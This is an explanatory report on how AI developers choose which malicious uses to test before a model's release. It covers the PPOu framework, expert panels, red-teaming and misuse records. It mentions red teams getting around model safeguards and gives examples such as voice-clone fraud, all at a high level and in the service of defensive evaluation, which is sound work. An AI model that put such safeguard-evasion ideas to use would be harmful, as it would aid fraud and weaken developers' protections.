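# Choosing which malicious uses of an AI model to test before release

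## Why testing an AI model for misuse starts with a list

A general-purpose AI model can write text, produce computer code, imitate a voice and do many other tasks, which also makes it useful to people who intend harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped guide, records that fraudsters already use AI tools to clone voices and trick victims into transferring money. Developers of the most capable models therefore run tests before release, called evaluations, to examine what a model can do or will do, and they base their release decisions partly on the results.

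A test can show only whether a model helps a particular kind of person do a particular harmful thing, not whether it "helps with harm" in general. A misuse application is a specific harmful task that a person might use a model for, such as cloning the voice of a victim's relative to get money. Someone has to decide which misuse applications to test before testing begins, and any they leave out will usually go unexamined until someone attempts them for real.

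### Many uses, expensive tests

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes the possible malicious uses of general-purpose systems as an "almost endless universe". Bengio and colleagues write that people use these models in such diverse ways that it is very difficult to design tests for everything that could go wrong. Even for the single skill of finding security flaws in software, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a set of tests covering every meaningfully different flaw would be impractical.

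But each test takes resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods of testing for the most serious kinds of misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

Automated assessments are the cheapest tests. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that testers can give to any model and a program can mark. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends automated assessments as a quick preliminary check, with closer testing if a model scores high, but warns that they lack accuracy.

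Red-teaming means having people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful things a model can be made to do. Human red-teamers bring judgement and specialist knowledge, but they need time. The exercises in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) gave people between 30 minutes and two weeks, and limits on time and resources restricted how much of the risk they could cover. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) acknowledges that organisations with less money may not manage this work at scale. It also notes that red-teaming can create information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information.

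Uplift trials are the most demanding tests to run. Uplift is how much better a threat actor does at a harmful task with the model than without it. A threat actor is the person or group who would misuse the model, described by skills, resources and aims. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Designing the protocol, obtaining ethical review, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). A reliable trial also needs many participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, cautions that AI company employees recruited as participants may have more technical skill than many of the threat actors they stand in for.

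A team running one two-month trial at a time would test six misuse applications in a year. By then, newer models would have made some of its results obsolete.

### System X, malicious use Y

Goldstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, proposed a common structure for this kind of assessment. They call the AI system X and the malicious use Y, and ask how likely bad actors are to use X for Y. Their framework is named after its three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

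In the plausibility stage, testers check whether the model can carry out a malicious use at all, even once. They work out which skills the use requires, decide what would count as the model doing it, and then try to make it happen, usually by red-teaming. If the model comes close, and further training or better tools could plausibly close the gap, Goldstein and Sastry would allow a safety margin and treat the use as plausible. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and it means that testers can fail to detect even a use on their list.

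At the performance stage, testers measure how well a model does a malicious task, including how reliably, at what cost, and how much better than the alternatives. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written by either people or a language model. Legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often than the human-written ones, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake the views of constituents.

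Comparing a model with existing tools can also reduce concern about a misuse. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the resulting paper attracted attention from policymakers and the press. The exercise did not test whether a chatbot did better than a search engine, so it did not measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. Later studies that did measure uplift gave what Goldstein and Sastry call a messier picture.

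The observed-use stage covers what people do in practice. Companies can monitor their own services, while journalists and outside investigators look for traces elsewhere. Researchers can also study databases of incidents, which are recorded cases of someone using an AI system for harm or attempting to. The exact application, the type of actor and the frequency all matter. For example, a developer that worried about terrorists asking a model for technical knowledge about weapons might find them using it to plan logistics. This evidence doesn't require guessing people's intentions, but it arrives after release and is skewed towards misuse that somebody detected.

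### Stage 0

All of this assumes that Y is known. Goldstein and Sastry cover the choice of Y in a preliminary step, "Stage 0", which takes up well under a page of their paper. They note that X will be fairly obvious, since it is the system a developer is about to release. The set of Ys is harder to establish. They name five ways to find candidates but leave a systematic review of methods outside their scope. They also accept that risk assessment is constrained by threat ideation, which means thinking up possible misuses before anyone has tested or observed them.

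Their conclusion illustrates the constraint with an example. An AI system that could synthesise a voice and operate a radio might intrude on the US Federal Aviation Administration's air-traffic control channels and cause a catastrophic accident. If nobody asks whether this could happen, red-teamers may never probe for the relevant abilities, and researchers may never test whether pilots would believe the voice. The developer might well have tested the same model's voice synthesis for fraud, but those tests would reveal little about whether it could fool pilots, because a pilot listening for a controller attends to different things than a parent listening for a child.

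Red-teamers do not always work from a list. Bengio and colleagues distinguish red-teaming within a specialist domain from open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore for new risks. Open-ended testers can find a use that nobody had written down, but they still have to think of something to try, so their tests are limited to what occurs to them during the session. Bengio and colleagues also report that a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly change which risks it covers. Open-ended red-teaming is probably best treated as another source of entries for the list.

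### From a broad worry to a single test

People who discuss such lists often misunderstand each other because some entries are broader than others. A list of misuses can include both "fraud" and "cloning a relative's voice," even though the first includes the second. The table breaks down voice-impersonation fraud from the broadest level to something a tester can run.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
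|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | A broad class of misuse applications | Fraud |
| Misuse application | One specific harmful task | Cloning a relative's voice to obtain money |
| Threat model | An account of who could cause the harm, by what steps and against what target | A fraudster with no technical training telephones a family, imitates one of its members and asks for money |
| Risk scenario | A threat model with a named type of actor, target, method and harm | A small criminal group calls retired people in the voice of a grandchild, and some of them lose their savings |
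| Test item | A single task with a rule for scoring it | Listeners hear genuine and cloned clips of consenting speakers and judge which are real |

Threat modelling is the structured procedure that produces the third row, and often the fourth. Gekker and colleagues place two steps between a risk scenario and a test. First, testers identify the critical capability, which is typically a bottleneck for the threat actor, the hardest part of the work, or something that lets the harm grow in scale. Then they set the threshold at which that capability becomes dangerous, before seeing any results, so that nobody argues about it afterwards. In the voice example, a practised fraudster already knows how to press a victim for money but can't convincingly imitate a particular person. A reasonable threshold might be the point at which listeners accept the clone as readily as the real speaker. If the scenario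 instead involved a group that did not speak its victims' language, the capability to test might be live translation.

Keeping the levels apart guards against two misreadings. First, a developer that tested a model only for deceptive emails can truthfully report that it tested for fraud, so readers may not notice that it missed other applications within that risk domain. Second, readers may infer too much from a single test item. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the clones fool listeners in a study, but it doesn't show how many families would pay, or how much money fraudsters would have obtained without the technology. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such crimes remain limited.

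### Omission and wasted tests

A list can go wrong by leaving out a misuse that matters or by including one that isn't worth testing.

Omitting a use is the more dangerous error because the developer sees only completed evaluations, with nothing to show that one is missing. If the company hosts the model, it may notice the misuse later, add the use to its list and restrict the service. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, has no such remedy. Zhang stresses that such a release is irreversible, which makes it more important that the developer thought of the right uses beforehand.

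Some evidence suggests that developers give this problem little formal attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' written plans for managing severe risks and found that none committed to a process for identifying new risk domains. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on that criterion. The grades measure written commitments, so a company could be doing more than it promises. Bengio and colleagues summarise the risks covered by twelve of these frameworks, and most entries concern cyberattacks, AI systems acting or conducting research autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They note that the frameworks put less emphasis on some other prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. Companies may test for these under other policies, but someone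 who treated the frameworks as a complete list would give too little weight to harms that are already happening.

Wasted tests do less damage, though they take money and specialists away from other work. A test is most clearly wasted when the model offers nothing beyond a web search for the use being tested. Testers often cannot tell when this is the case, because red-team reports rarely compare the model with conventional tools, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out. Individual test items can also be wasted. Gekker and colleagues found that a student hacking competition, which several teams had used to measure dangerous cyber skills, included puzzles about finding a path through a maze or navigating a tree of data. Solving these puzzles shows some knowledge of computer science but very little about how useful the model would be to an attacker. Tests that are too strict can also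 lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, and decision-makers may then distrust the next warning.

With a fixed budget, a longer list omits fewer malicious uses but leaves less testing for each. Gekker and colleagues argue that a large number of poor evaluations is usually about as uninformative as a single good one. Cheap benchmarks can screen many uses before the expensive work begins, but they don't remove the trade-off, because someone must still name a use before anyone can write questions about it.

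### Five ways to find the entries

Goldstein and Sastry's five routes differ in where the ideas come from:

- Developers can ask specialists in different fields what worries them, informally or through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing out judgements and combining them.
- They can study past incidents and the misuse of related technologies, including earlier AI systems.
- They can start from a risk taxonomy, an ordered set of categories and subcategories of harm, and work down to specific applications.
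- They can use threat modelling to look for the points at which an attacker could exploit a high-risk system.
- They can take up the concerns that policymakers have already voiced.

In practice, developers combine these routes. Bengio and colleagues identify threat modelling and risk taxonomies as prominent methods, and also list expert consultation. They include some methods that Goldstein and Sastry do not name, such as forecasting, scenario planning and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Their table of methods does not include policymakers' concerns, although governments clearly influence which risks developers attend to. For example, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Meta's framework combines several methods. It starts with a short list of catastrophic outcomes, uses threat modelling to develop scenarios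 that could lead to each, and then gives examples of the capabilities that would make those scenarios possible.

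## Asking domain experts

Developers often begin by asking people who already know a field. A fraud investigator can tell them where telephone scams usually fail. An engineer who builds language models probably doesn't know this, and might spend weeks testing whether a model writes persuasive scripts even though fraudsters already have plenty of them.

The strongest argument for letting specialists lead is that they know which steps of a harmful task are hard, so they can identify the bottlenecks that most deserve testing. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, apply this reasoning to cyberattacks. If attackers rarely get past a certain stage unaided, and a language model makes that stage much easier, a developer knows to direct its tests and safeguards there.

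Specialists can also assess harms that have no record, such as a kind of attack that has never happened. Murray and colleagues argue that early estimates of AI risk must therefore rely heavily on expert judgement. They point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

Specialists are also likely to think of more uses. In 2024 two US non-profits, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, commented on draft government guidance about managing misuse. They argued that specialists in areas such as cyberattacks or CBRN weapons know more misuse strategies than generalists do, so a red team that includes them is likely to overlook fewer. They cited Anthropic among the developers that favour putting such specialists on red teams. Goldstein and Sastry's air-traffic control example supports this argument,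 because a pilot is far more likely than a chatbot engineer to ask what a synthetic voice could do on a radio channel.

### Generating, ranking and estimating

Organisers may want an expert panel to generate threats, rank them, or estimate how likely one is. For voice cloning, generating means thinking of a scam call to a grandparent. Ranking means deciding whether to test that call before another threat, such as a forged identity document. Estimating might mean giving the probability that a small criminal group with the model deceives a family.

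Generating ideas, making estimates and ranking items require different conditions. People generate ideas more freely when nobody criticises them, but estimates improve when somebody challenges them. Ranking works only if the items are of similar breadth, because a broad category such as "fraud" will outrank a narrow one such as "cloning a relative's voice" on almost any measure of harm. Organisers can choose among four common procedures.

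| Procedure | What happens | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Open workshop | Participants hear briefings, then propose and compare threats aloud | Sharing knowledge between fields |
| Nominal group | Participants write ideas alone, and the organisers pool the lists and remove duplicates | Generating |
| Delphi | Experts rate items privately and give reasons, see the panel's anonymous answers, and revise over several rounds | Ranking |
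| IDEA | Experts investigate a question and estimate alone, discuss it, then estimate again, and the organisers aggregate the final answers | Estimating |

The divisions are not strict. Some Delphi organisers use the opening round to collect new items, and many workshops end with a vote. But a panel that is good at one job may be poor at another, so it matters which job the organisers gave it.

### Writing ideas down before talking

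Asking specialists separately may produce a longer list of malicious uses than having them brainstorm together. Osborn, whose influential 1957 book promoted brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the ideas of sets of four people who had worked alone, counting repeated ideas once, to make what researchers call nominal groups. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

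*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this type. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find the cause. They considered free riding (members leave the work to others), evaluation apprehension (members fear looking foolish) and production blocking (only one member can speak at a time). While waiting to speak, members may forget an idea, decide it is no longer relevant, or lose their train of thought as they listen. Participants who expected the researchers to assess them individually produced more ideas, but a large gap between groups and individuals remained. Fear of evaluation lowered the output of people working alone, though a further experiment cast doubt on it as a major cause of the gap. When Diehl and Stroebe manipulated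 blocking directly, they found that it accounted for most of the gap.

Diehl and Stroebe discuss some older studies that bear on expert panels. In a 1969 study, Collaros and Anderson told the members of some groups that everyone else had worked in such groups before. Those groups produced the fewest ideas, and members who believed they were sitting with experts reported more reluctance to speak. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that these members may have thought their own contributions dispensable. An expert panel deliberately creates much the same condition. Harkins and Petty found in 1982 that people produced more ideas when they believed each member of the group had a different topic. The organiser of a fraud panel could use this by giving one specialist telephone scams and another forged documents.

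Later reviews mostly support the finding. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined earlier results and found that interacting groups did worse in both the quantity and quality of their ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups and when participants spoke their ideas instead of writing them. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010) reviews three decades of research and reports that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones. A group might therefore benefit from sharing ideas if nobody has to wait to speak. That favours having specialists write alone, read one another's lists, and write again before any discussion.

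The same review found that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A panel that generates and prunes its list in one meeting may therefore discard the unusual threats, which a developer is least likely to have thought of already.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to threat ideation. In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, and both the participants and the topic differ greatly from virologists discussing pathogens. When they wrote, the evidence on the quality of ideas was also less consistent than the evidence on quantity. Still, specialists also have to wait their turn to speak, and asking them to write down their ideas first takes almost no extra effort.

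### The UCL workshop on future crime

In February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) and its Dawes Centre for Future Crime held a two-day residential workshop on how criminals and terrorists might exploit AI over the next 15 years. *AI-enabled future crime* (2020) describes the workshop, which was an unusually complete attempt to turn expert opinion into a ranked list.

Before anyone arrived, the organisers collected many of the examples, both existing and predicted, from academic papers, the news, fiction and popular culture. They treated fiction and popular culture as a sign of current anxieties. They sorted the examples by whether someone used AI to commit a crime, defeated an AI system, or used AI to prevent crime, and tagged them by the technology involved.

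Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, 10 from the public sector and 7 from private companies. The public-sector group included people from the police, the National Crime Agency and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Most delegates were based in the UK. The organisers ran sessions on four themes: patterns and predictions, fake content, surveillance and biometrics, and autonomous machines and software. Each session opened with a briefing on the technology and on crimes the organisers had already identified. Delegates then worked in mixed groups of four to six, where they could add crimes of their own, and rated each crime on four dimensions:

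- Harm covered damage to victims or to society, including terror.
- Criminal profit meant how far the criminal would achieve an aim, whether money, fear or damage to a reputation.
- Achievability meant how feasible the crime would be, given the technology, data and skill it required.
- Defeatability meant how hard the crime would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable, so a high score indicated a crime that was difficult to stop.

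The organisers told delegates to judge each dimension separately. A group assessing harm, for example, had to assume that the crime would succeed.

Delegates used a simplified form of q-sorting, a method of ranking items into a fixed shape. Each group had one grid per dimension, with 16 squares arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it in a column, from least to most worrying. Because the grid has few squares at either end, groups concentrated on picking out extreme cases and spent less time arguing over items in the middle.

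Afterwards the organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, averaged the groups' scores and standardised them. They then gave each crime an overall score:

min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum represents the likelihood that criminals could carry out the crime, and the second represents its impact. The crime's score is the smaller of the two, so it ranks high only if both are high. For example, a crime with +1.5 for likelihood and −0.3 for impact would score −0.3.

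| Level of concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Misuse of military robots; "snake oil" (fraudulent products sold as AI); data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; online eviction (cutting someone off from essential online services); tricking face recognition; market bombing (manipulating trades to damage an economy or a competitor) |
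| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forging art or music |

The paper's totals are slightly inconsistent. It reports ratings for 18 crimes but describes 20, and mentions six groups in the text but five in the caption to its ranking.

Audio and video impersonation ranked first overall, and forgery ranked last. Impersonation scored high on all four dimensions. Delegates imagined, for example, someone posing as an elderly person's child on a video call to gain access to money. Tailored phishing, in which deceptive messages are written to suit each victim, scored only slightly above average for harm but high on the other three dimensions. Driverless vehicles ranked high even though delegates thought ordinary barriers and traffic restrictions would stop many attacks.

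The position of stalking shows how much a ranking depends on its criteria. Delegates rated its harm as low because each case centres on one person and the crime does not grow in scale, though the paper stresses that such crimes can still be extremely damaging. Throughout the exercise, delegates tended to rank severe harm to individuals below lesser or vaguer harm to many people. Someone who gives more weight to individual suffering could agree with all the delegates' factual judgements and still rank the crimes differently.

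A developer could not use this ranking directly as a list of misuses to test. Data poisoning and tricking face recognition are attacks on AI systems, not uses of a general-purpose model, and snake oil needs no working AI. The crimes also differ greatly in breadth. Burglar robots are close to a single application, whereas stalking also covered domestic abuse and other coercive relationships. The organisers acknowledge that this made comparison difficult, and that topical worries such as election interference influenced the discussion. A news story about a new text generator broke during the workshop, and delegates rated AI-written fake news as highly achievable.

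### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Experts in a Delphi study do not have to meet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare 24 AI risks from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. For most questions, they rated only the risks they said they knew about.

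In September 2025 each expert gave a first set of ratings and could add reasons. They rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each outcome was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific protections, and once assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. In October the researchers showed the experts the distribution of the panel's answers and the reasons, without names, and invited them to revise their ratings. The researchers repeated this in November. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed the three rounds.

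Without new protections, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic protections, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 remained at 5% or more. For cyberattacks and weapons, the category most relevant to severe misuse, the average estimate was 21% without new protections and 12% with them. Of all participants, 26.8% named this category among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other.

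"Catastrophic" here covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

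The order of the most severe risks carries little information because the top five had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from cyberattacks and weapons differed by half a percentage point, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

The absolute numbers should also be read with caution, because Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts.

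The main difficulty for someone drawing up a test list is that the categories are broad. Only three of the 24 fall under malicious actors and misuse. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study and defines its terms, puts fraud, scams, blackmail, impersonation and the creation of humiliating or sexual images into one category. A single rating for that category can't show whether experts worry more about cloned voices or sexual images. The cyberattacks and weapons category is just as broad, and ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that finer categories would have meant more work than the experts could sustain over three rounds.

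The study's questions were also about harm from AI across society, so the answers do not measure what any particular model would add. A developer could reasonably use the study to argue that cyberattacks deserve a large share of the testing budget, but would need another source to decide which cyberattacks to test.

### One probability at a time

The IDEA protocol suits much narrower questions. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?*, it is for questions about a quantity or a probability that have a factual answer, but for which nobody can collect the data. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) sets out the protocol for ecologists, who often have to advise on threatened species with incomplete data.

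Murray and colleagues tried the protocol on AI misuse. They imagined a criminal group that deceives its way into a large company's systems, installs malicious software, and steals or extorts money. They divided this scenario into six parts and asked experts about only one, the chance that the group would develop and deploy the software successfully. To keep the question manageable, they told the experts to assume that the group already had access to the model's capabilities, which left out how likely the group was to get that access.

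Murray and colleagues linked the question to Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle indicates its difficulty. They picked five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to estimate the criminals' chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The experts received a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had estimated as the chance of success without a model.

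Each puzzle took 15 minutes:

1. Experts investigated. They read the material, entered an estimate and wrote a short justification, all within seven and a half minutes.
2. They then saw the estimates of others in their group and discussed them for five minutes with a moderator. The aim was to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement.
3. They had two and a half minutes to give a final estimate.
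4. The researchers aggregated the answers mathematically.

The experts estimated that models available in 2024 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they estimated 40% to 65%. The 2024 models are long out of date, and the exercise is more useful for what it showed about the method than for the estimates.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. They excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question, even though the discussion stage is partly meant to catch such misunderstandings. The remaining experts disagreed widely. They had all started from the same baseline, which probably made their answers more similar, so their independent views may have differed even more.

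The pilot covered one step of one scenario in two hours. Repeating it for every step of every misuse application on a long list would take far more specialist time than most developers could get. IDEA is therefore most useful late in the process, when a developer has a short list and a major decision depends on a particular number.

### How OpenAI chooses its specialists

Developers also use specialists as testers, and these testers can change the list of malicious uses as they work through it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* explains how the company chooses testers.

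OpenAI's own staff make the first choice of areas to test, because they see early results and know what the developers expect the model to do better. They also consider the context, how people will probably use the system, and earlier problems with the company's content policies. Ideally, they give each area a question or hypothesis about what the risk is, whom it affects, and who or what poses it.

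An appendix lists 16 possible areas, including cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, elections, law and medicine. Several of them come with sample questions about where a capability would "meaningfully alter the risk landscape" by changing the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved. These questions focus testers on uplift rather than on outputs that merely look alarming.

OpenAI then recruits people with expertise in those areas. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people with experience of misleading images and bias. Recruits may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that offer red-teaming as a service. OpenAI also considers people's age, gender, location and languages.

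Once they start, testers can narrow or widen the areas that staff chose. Some receive a fixed domain and threat model, while others explore freely. During tests of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, red-teamers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used recordings from the tests to build safeguards and an automated evaluation. Specialists' discoveries can thus become permanent entries on the list, and the company can check later models for them with little effort.

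External specialists join after someone else has set the scope of the tests. In December 2024, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. In its account of the workshop, CSET (2025) observes that a company organising a red team is in effect predicting how its model will affect the world. The company uses those predictions to choose who joins the team and what they test, so the tests can miss effects it failed to predict.

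### Where expert panels go wrong

CSET's observation points to a circularity, because a developer has to name a domain before it can invite that domain's experts. A developer that has never thought about air traffic will not consult air traffic controllers, however good its procedure for questioning them. CSET suggests adding public red-teaming exercises and controlled releases to small groups of users, whose behaviour could reveal uses that the organisers did not expect. Both bring in people whom no one chose with a particular risk in mind, but they also give more people early access to a model whose dangers are still unclear.

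Panels can also be too narrow within a domain the developer did consider. CDT and Data & Society warn that specialists in complex cyberattacks may neglect simple phishing, and that researchers who modify pathogens may overlook how a model could spread false information during an outbreak. They recommend adding people who study the social side of each harm, such as public health professionals for biological risks and specialists in deception for cyberattacks. For sexual images made without consent, they recommend including victims' advocates. They also note that OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-4 red team did not represent the full range of relevant expertise.

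These additions would make panels larger, slower and harder to run. But they would help panels identify the cheap methods that many criminals prefer, which specialists in technical attacks have little professional reason to study.

Analysts make a related error, called mirror-imaging, when they assume that an opponent thinks as they do. A specialist may picture an attacker with a specialist's patience, training and preference for elegant methods. The resulting list will include difficult attacks that few people would attempt and miss clumsy ones that many would. CSET similarly notes that testers may not resemble the ordinary users or highly skilled attackers they stand in for.

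Experts who assume that attackers know as much as they do are not always exaggerating the threat. CDT and Data & Society point out that many potential attackers know a great deal about the field in which they mean to cause harm, and a specialist is a realistic substitute for them. The sensible remedy is to specify the type of threat actor before asking for ideas, as OpenAI does by asking "posed by whom", and to include people who have dealt with real offenders. The UCL workshop included police and crime agency staff for this or a similar reason.

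Changes in procedure can reduce groupthink, in which members of a group suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. Delphi organisers remove names from the answers, so that a junior member can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. Murray and colleagues put people from the same organisation in different groups and collected private estimates before any discussion. Neither measure fully prevents groupthink. Delphi participants still see what most of the panel thinks and may move towards it, and anonymity can't help when everyone on the panel has read the same papers and shares the same assumptions. It is therefore worth publishing the spread of answers along with the average, and keeping a threat that only one expert named until somebody has examined it.

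The last weakness is that experts who know the domain but not the model are more exposed to the capability elicitation problem. A biologist may conclude from a few refusals or poor answers that the model is harmless, when a determined attacker would try harder. CDT and Data & Society cite earlier research in which a red team's success depended largely on whether it could get around the model's safeguards. They prefer to pair subject specialists with people who know how to do this. Training the specialists or giving them written instructions would take fewer resources, but CDT and Data & Society warn that minimal preparation is likely to produce less capable teams.

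*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* notes that as models reason about more advanced subjects, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous or merely sounds impressive. Presumably few people can do this for the most specialised weapons risks. Some of them also have their own research or business interests, and OpenAI lists the unfair advantage they could gain from early access as a risk of external red teaming.

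## Learning from recorded misuse and from earlier technologies

The strongest reason to start from records of misuse is that they describe what some attackers have already done, while specialists can describe what an attacker might do with a model. Once someone has cloned a voice to steal money, the developer doesn't have to guess whether the crime is feasible or whether the reward would seem worth the effort to a fraudster.

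Recorded misuse can also help testers predict further cases. Goldstein and Sastry note that similar actors tend to face similar incentives and constraints, so if one gang profits from a method, others in the same trade may well try it. Records can show where fears differ from actual misuse. Public discussion was focused on sophisticated attacks when Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined media reports for *Generative AI Misuse*, but they found that most offenders used easily available tools in ways that took little technical skill.

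### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, 2026, in *TIME*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically gathers news stories about both incidents and hazards, meaning potential dangers.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor produce very different totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Both totals include incidents that are not misuse. When *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, unreliable outputs and bias were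 the most common failures. A developer looking for malicious uses has to filter out such incidents first.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much incident totals depend on the counting rules. They searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned only 12 matches, yet the researchers estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few entries described whole platforms. These self-harm cases are not malicious use, but anyone counting scams would meet the same difficulty.

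Developers that host their own models have a more direct source because they can examine what users typed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the company's procedure. Investigators take leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user was. Then they ban the accounts and use the findings to strengthen safeguards.

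Anthropic assembled one dataset from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Because the dataset includes only accounts Anthropic caught, that share partly reflects which misuse the company tries to detect. OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports about their own services. Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch a particular misuse.

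A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with the copies, so journalists and open-source investigators, who work from publicly available evidence, matter more. They can follow criminal forums, study leaked chat logs or interview people involved in the misuse. Goldstein and Sastry cite a CNN investigation that found disinformation workers in Ghana sharing a rent-free apartment and working from phones, not laptops, details that technical evidence alone would probably not have revealed.

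Analysts can also look for patterns across a developer's usage logs. Reading individual conversations is slow and intrudes on users, so *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Anthropic that lets analysts find patterns without seeing most of the content. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards very small groups. The model then describes each remaining group and arranges the descriptions in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Anthropic used the system to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were sending prompts with a similar structure.

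Logs have gaps too. Some services promise customers that nobody will retain their prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that used such a service to hide what its customers were asking.

### Google DeepMind's 191 cases

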